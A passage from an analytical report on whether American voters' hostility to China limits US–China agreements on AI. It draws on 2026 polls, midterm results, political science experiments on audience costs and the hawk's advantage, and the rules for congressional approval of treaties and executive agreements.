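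A proper test would describe the same AI agreement with China to everyone, and tell randomly chosen groups that Trump supports it, that he opposes it, or nothing about his position. Democrats' answers would matter as much as Republicans'. Most voters in both parties now favor cooperation, but Reagan Foundation (2026) found that foreign policy positions the parties once shared were at risk of being held by only one party at a time, depending on who was president. If voters came to see cooperation with China on AI as Trump's policy, it could gain some Republicans and lose some of the Democrats who now support it most.

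## How voters' views limit or free negotiators

Hostility toward China can hold back an AI agreement if politicians fear that voters will punish them for it, or if members of Congress refuse to approve it. The fear is justified only if enough voters care about China or AI to change their vote, and a refusal matters only if the agreement needs Congress's approval. In 2026 few Americans seem to have based their vote on China, and none of the understandings between Trump and Xi on AI needed a vote in Congress.

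### How much China and AI matter to voters

AI looks fairly important to voters when they rate each issue separately, but unimportant when they can choose only one or two. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports ratings that registered voters gave between 28 September and 4 October, just after the White House announced the AI dialogue with Beijing. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters to name, in their own words, the issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) reports a May survey in which 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts picked their top two issues from a list.

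| Poll | Type of question | Economy | Foreign policy | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, September–October | Share calling the issue very important | 84% | 57% | 44% |
| Pew Research Center, July | One issue, in the voter's own words | 29% | 4% | under 4% |
| Navigator Research, May | Two issues from a list | – | 1%, plus 6% for the conflict with Iran | 2% |

AI ranked 11th of the 16 issues on Pew's autumn list, where voters could call every issue very important. Navigator's 2% amounts to about 30 people. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI also came last of 13 issues in a September survey of 1,502 registered voters. A new group launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who favors stricter AI rules, sponsored the survey, so the group had no obvious reason to want AI to rank last.

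China is harder to assess because pollsters rarely list it as a separate issue. A voter worried about Chinese imports may choose the economy, and one worried about Taiwan may choose foreign policy. Pew's July question avoided this problem by letting people name any issue, and fewer than 4% named China.

Foreign policy can become much more important to voters when a crisis affects them. In October, 47% of registered voters told Gallup that the war in Iran was extremely important to their vote, and another 30% called it very important, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. The economy and healthcare each got 50% for "extremely important", within the margin of error of the Iran figure. The low figures for AI and China come from a year without such a crisis. A clash over Taiwan, or an AI accident that Americans blamed on China, could make relations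 with Beijing matter as much to voters as the war in Iran.

### When a minority counts for more

A politician deciding whether to back an agreement needs to know how many people on each side would change their vote over it. If S is the share of voters who support the agreement and O the share who oppose it, the net effect of backing it is

votes gained − votes lost = (S × a) − (O × b)

where a is the proportion of supporters who would vote for a candidate because of the issue, and b is the proportion of opponents who would vote against one.

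A candidate can lose votes by backing an agreement that most voters support, if its opponents are more likely to vote on the issue. If 79% of voters support an agreement, as in NTI's poll on cooperation with China, and the other 21% oppose it, a candidate who backs it gains 0.79 points and loses 1.05 when 1% of supporters and 5% of opponents vote on the issue. Opponents would have to be nearly four times as likely as supporters to vote on it before the candidate lost votes overall. With the 51–49 split that Fox News found on coordinating with other countries, opponents would only have to be slightly more likely to do so.

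No pollster seems to have measured a and b for an AI agreement. In Pew's autumn survey, AI was very important to 54% of voters who supported Democratic candidates for Congress and to 34% of those who supported Republicans. Democrats are also more supportive of working with China on AI, so the voters who care most about AI may lean toward an agreement. Those who care most about China could lean against one, because the Americans most hostile to China are older Republicans. A pollster could settle this by asking supporters and opponents of an agreement whether they would reject a candidate who disagreed with them.

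Small groups can also have influence through money. Gold reports that Bores was one of the AI industry's main targets when he ran for Congress in New York and lost. It's unclear from one race whether the industry's opposition caused his defeat, but other candidates may take it as a warning.

### What decided the 2026 midterms

China was not among the main issues of the November election. About 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). CBS News (2026) described the result as a referendum on Trump. In its exit polls, most voters said his tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration enforcement had gone too far and attacking Iran had been the wrong decision. Some of those tariffs were on Chinese goods, so relations with China may have lost Republicans votes, but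 because of higher prices rather than any softness toward Beijing.

AI did matter in the election, through the issue of data centers. In an NBC News exit poll cited by Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data center construction, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an analysis by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo.

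These figures seem to conflict with AI's last place among 13 issues. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since a voter can call data centers a major factor and still care more about a dozen other issues. But many people also oppose data centers for local reasons. When the researchers asked adults in August to explain their views, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Still, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), people who think AI does more harm than good also tend to oppose a data center in their community.

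It is less clear how many votes the issue changed. Opponents of data centers preferred Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives by 48% to 25%, and the researchers still found a link after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But some voters may have turned against data centers because a candidate they already liked opposed them. The survey also had only 1,000 respondents.

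The campaigns show that opponents can use an issue against a politician who has a record on it when voters can connect it to their own lives, as they could connect data centers to their bills and neighborhoods. In Ohio, Democrats attacked Senator Jon Husted for voting for tax breaks for data centers, and he lost to Sherrod Brown. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make his state the center of AI development, then announced a halt to new permits as opposition grew. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the halt was "in name only" and won.

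Opponents of the AI dialogue with Beijing can't attack members of Congress for voting for it, since none did, and it costs households nothing. An agreement that slowed AI development might even appeal to people who dislike data centers, since companies would need fewer of them.

### Whether voters punish leaders for backing down

In political science, an audience cost is the support a leader loses by making a public commitment and then abandoning it. Michael Tomz measured it in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) with an experiment on American adults. Everyone read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. Some were told that the president stayed out, and others that he threatened to push the invader back and then did nothing. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher among those told of the threat.

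That penalty may be smaller outside an experiment. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argue in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that some respondents disapprove of the threat itself, so only part of the 16 points is punishment for inconsistency. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that presidents lose less support if they say that new information changed their minds. All of these experiments also measure approval of a single decision, and few people would change their vote over one decision.

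Trump's tariffs on China are the closest real case. He raised them to 145% in April 2025 and cut them to 30% under a truce the next month, yet in March 2026, 71% of Republicans were confident that he could make good decisions about China. The retreat might have cost him some support, which can't be ruled out without an earlier figure, but most of his party still had confidence in him on China.

How much an AI agreement would hurt Trump politically would depend on what he agreed to. The Los Angeles Times reports that he has resisted slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. In September, at the same meeting where he and Xi agreed on an incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Capping American AI development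 would contradict both positions, but exchanging warnings about accidents doesn't.

Trump would have two ways to reduce the political damage from accepting a cap. If China accepted the same cap, he could say his reason for refusing one no longer applied. After a serious AI accident, he could cite new information, the excuse that worked in Levendusky and Horowitz's experiment.

The president also has little support to lose on this issue. In the AP-NORC survey, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, which leaves at most a third who could turn against him. Many of the 67% want AI development to slow down and might welcome a change of policy. But the remaining third probably includes much of his base, and he may care more about losing them than about winning over people who vote for the other party.

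### The hawk's advantage

According to an old saying, only Nixon could go to China. President Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, so few Americans could accuse him of weakness when he visited Beijing in 1972. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested this idea in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), using survey experiments about a future American president in a dispute with China over the Arctic. They randomly varied whether the president was known as a hawk, who favors military strength, or a dove, who favors diplomacy. They also varied whether he made a conciliatory move or kept to existing policy.

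Mattes and Weeks found that hawks lost less public support than doves did when they were conciliatory, because respondents had more confidence in a peace effort when a hawk pursued it and tended to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. Hawks kept this advantage even when the effort failed. That matters for an AI agreement because nobody can yet promise that Beijing would keep one.

Trump partly fits this description. He started two trade wars with China, and his voters are more hostile to it than other Americans are. Polls taken after the Beijing summit are consistent with a hawk's advantage. In the Reagan Institute's summer survey, at most 44% found his China policy too soft, and the rest called it about right or too tough. By July most Americans favored cooperation with China, and Kafura notes that Trump has moved in that direction since May. This brought him closer to the majority but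 further from most of his MAGA supporters, who still want to limit China's power.

But the polls can't show that Trump's reputation made the difference. Americans had been warming to China since 2023, and they might have accepted the same policy from a president of either party. His reputation is also less clear than those in the experiment, because he has praised Xi and met him three times in a year. After a fourth or fifth friendly summit, voters might mostly stop seeing him as a hawk.

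Trump's successor would not inherit this advantage. A Democratic president who continued the AI dialogue would have to defend the same agreement without Trump's reputation, and Republicans who now trust Trump's judgment would have less reason to accept it.

### What officials believe voters want

Politicians respond to what they think voters want, and they are often wrong about it. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state legislative politicians in 2012 and 2014. They asked the politicians to estimate their constituents' opinions on nine issues, then compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion in each district. Politicians of both parties overestimated support for conservative policies. Republicans overestimated it more than Democrats did, in some cases by over 20 points. Broockman and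 Skovron suspect this happens because conservative citizens contact their legislators more often.

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) that senior congressional staffers also misjudged their constituents' opinions, and that those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information were further off. AI companies lobby Congress heavily, and many of them argue that regulation would help China. Staffers who often hear this argument could come to believe that voters agree with it.

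Policymakers have also misjudged public opinion on foreign policy. In the 1990s, Steven Kull and I. M. Destler interviewed members of Congress, their staff and other policy professionals for *Misreading the Public* (1999). Most interviewees thought Americans wanted to withdraw from world affairs, but polls showed that most Americans wanted to stay involved and share the burden with other countries.

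Surveys that put the same questions about China to experts and the public measure how far the two groups disagree, but they don't test whether experts know what the public thinks. For example, *Mapping the Future of U.S. China Policy* (2020), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that experts were more willing than the public to accept risks in defending allies and partners against China. Those experts may still have judged public opinion correctly. An official can understand voters well and ignore them, and agreeing with voters doesn't show that an official has read them correctly.

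Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) provides some evidence on AI. In this April survey, senior congressional staffers predicted which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms.

| Issue | All staffers | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation and the cost of living | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| The economy | 74% | 68% | 80% |
| National security and foreign policy | 23% | 16% | 29% |
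| Tariffs and trade | 15% | 13% | 17% |
| AI and data centers | 6% | 7% | 5% |

The staffers were right about the economy, and their low figure for AI fits the polls in which voters could pick only a few issues. They may have underestimated how important data centers are to voters, 23% of whom later called the issue crucial, but the two questions are too different for a direct comparison.

This survey measures how important staffers think AI is to voters, but not which policies they think voters want. None of the studies above asked officials to estimate public support for an AI agreement with China, and no other published survey seems to have done so. Researchers could easily test how well staffers estimate that support by asking them to guess how many voters chose cooperation in the NTI and Fox News polls, then comparing the guesses with the results.

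Officials who overestimate public hostility to cooperation may avoid agreements that voters would accept. Officials could also overestimate support. One who reads only the headline of a commissioned poll may expect 85% of voters to support an agreement, then find that far fewer support one with drawbacks.

### Which agreements need Congress

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. Congress can also approve an international agreement as an ordinary law, which takes a majority in both the Senate and the House. A president can make other agreements, called executive agreements, on his own authority. A dialogue or a joint statement usually creates no legal duties and needs no approval, although the executive branch must report many such documents to Congress.

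A president has limited choice among these forms. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 requires either a treaty or approval by law for any agreement that obliges the United States to limit its armed forces or weapons in a militarily significant way. A promise to a foreign government also doesn't usually give a president the power to order private companies to stop lawful work. The last column of the table applies these rules to the agreements that pollsters and negotiators have discussed. Some entries are judgments because nobody has drafted most of these agreements.

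| Agreement with China | Likely form | Would Congress have to approve it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | Dialogue or executive agreement | No |
| Sharing methods for testing advanced models | Dialogue or executive agreement | No |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Joint understanding | No, unless it became a binding limit on weapons |
| Chip sales in exchange for safety commitments | Change to export rules | Probably not, but Congress could forbid the sales |
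| Shared rules against engineered pathogens | Executive agreement, perhaps with new laws for laboratories | Possibly |
| Ban on lethal autonomous weapons | Treaty, or agreement approved by law | Yes |
| Binding cap on AI development | Treaty or agreement approved by law, plus a law to bind companies | Almost certainly |

Public support doesn't determine which agreements need Congress. A ban on autonomous weapons kept 74% support after people heard the arguments against it, yet 34 senators could stop it. Chip sales in exchange for safety commitments would probably be the least popular agreement in the table, but Trump could authorize the sales himself. To stop him, Congress would have to pass a law and probably override his veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers.

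Public support does not guarantee votes in the Senate. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, although polls had found large majorities in favor. Few people chose candidates based on the issue, so senators could oppose the treaty at little electoral risk. An AI treaty could also fail despite public support. Thirty-four votes are enough to block a treaty, and each party holds more seats than that, so either could block it alone. A Republican senator may also worry more about MAGA voters in a primary than about the national majority.

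An agreement that bypasses Congress is easier to reach but also to abandon. President Barack Obama did not submit the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it three years later without needing anyone's consent. Beijing could reasonably expect a successor to abandon an AI promise made by a president with two years left in office.

Congress can also hinder agreements that it doesn't have to approve. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expects hearings, investigations and oversight to complicate the administration's China policy after the midterms, but also expects Trump's own preferences to remain influential, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) VOA lists Taiwan, trade, Chinese investment and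 human rights as likely subjects of pressure. It doesn't list AI, but Congress could easily raise it through chip sales.

### Blocked, free or open to attack

The events of 2026 suggest that hostility to China does not block AI agreements in general. About seven in ten Americans viewed China unfavorably that year, yet the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", agreed on an incident channel and reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. The White House announced the dialogue and the channel less than six weeks before the midterm election, and neither seems to have played any part in it.

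These agreements are modest, and hostility might still prevent a larger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The lack of such a treaty wouldn't by itself show that voters prevented it. Trump gives China as his reason for not wanting to slow AI down, which could be his own view, the industry's argument or a guess about what his supporters want. The wider public doesn't share his position. Even after hearing about the risk of a Chinese lead, only a minority of voters want AI developed as fast as possible.

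The evidence better supports the view that a president has wide freedom to act, at least where he doesn't need Congress. Chan thinks Trump has "more leeway" to approve talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead in AI, a reason unrelated to voters. Espionage allegations involving Nvidia, which China's foreign ministry called groundless, also tested that freedom when they dominated the news just before the Shenzhen summit, but the talks went ahead. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had not discussed the affair and that Washington would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Most Americans tell pollsters they want something close to this combination of talks and chip restrictions, although the administration had its own reasons for both.

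Much of this freedom comes from voters' inattention, which is a less secure basis for it than their approval would be. No published poll seems to have asked Americans about the September dialogue or the incident channel. YouGov found the public divided in November over Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin, but that meeting covered much more than AI. A pollster could measure opinion of the channel, and test whether partisan feeling had begun to shape it, by describing the channel to half of a sample as an agreement between the two countries and to the other half as Trump's agreement with Xi.

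A third possibility is that hostility to China mainly gives politicians material for attacking their opponents. This is plausible, but the AI talks have provided little evidence for it so far. Democrats had better issues to attack on in 2026, and most of their voters favor cooperation with China. Some Republican voters might have responded to such an attack, but Republican politicians would have been attacking their own president.

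Under a Democratic president, Republicans would no longer have that reason to hold back, and the new president would probably lack the hawk's advantage. A treaty would also put every senator's vote on record, like Husted's vote on data centers. A deal that included chip sales would be the most likely target, because most voters already oppose those sales and an opponent could explain the objection in one sentence.
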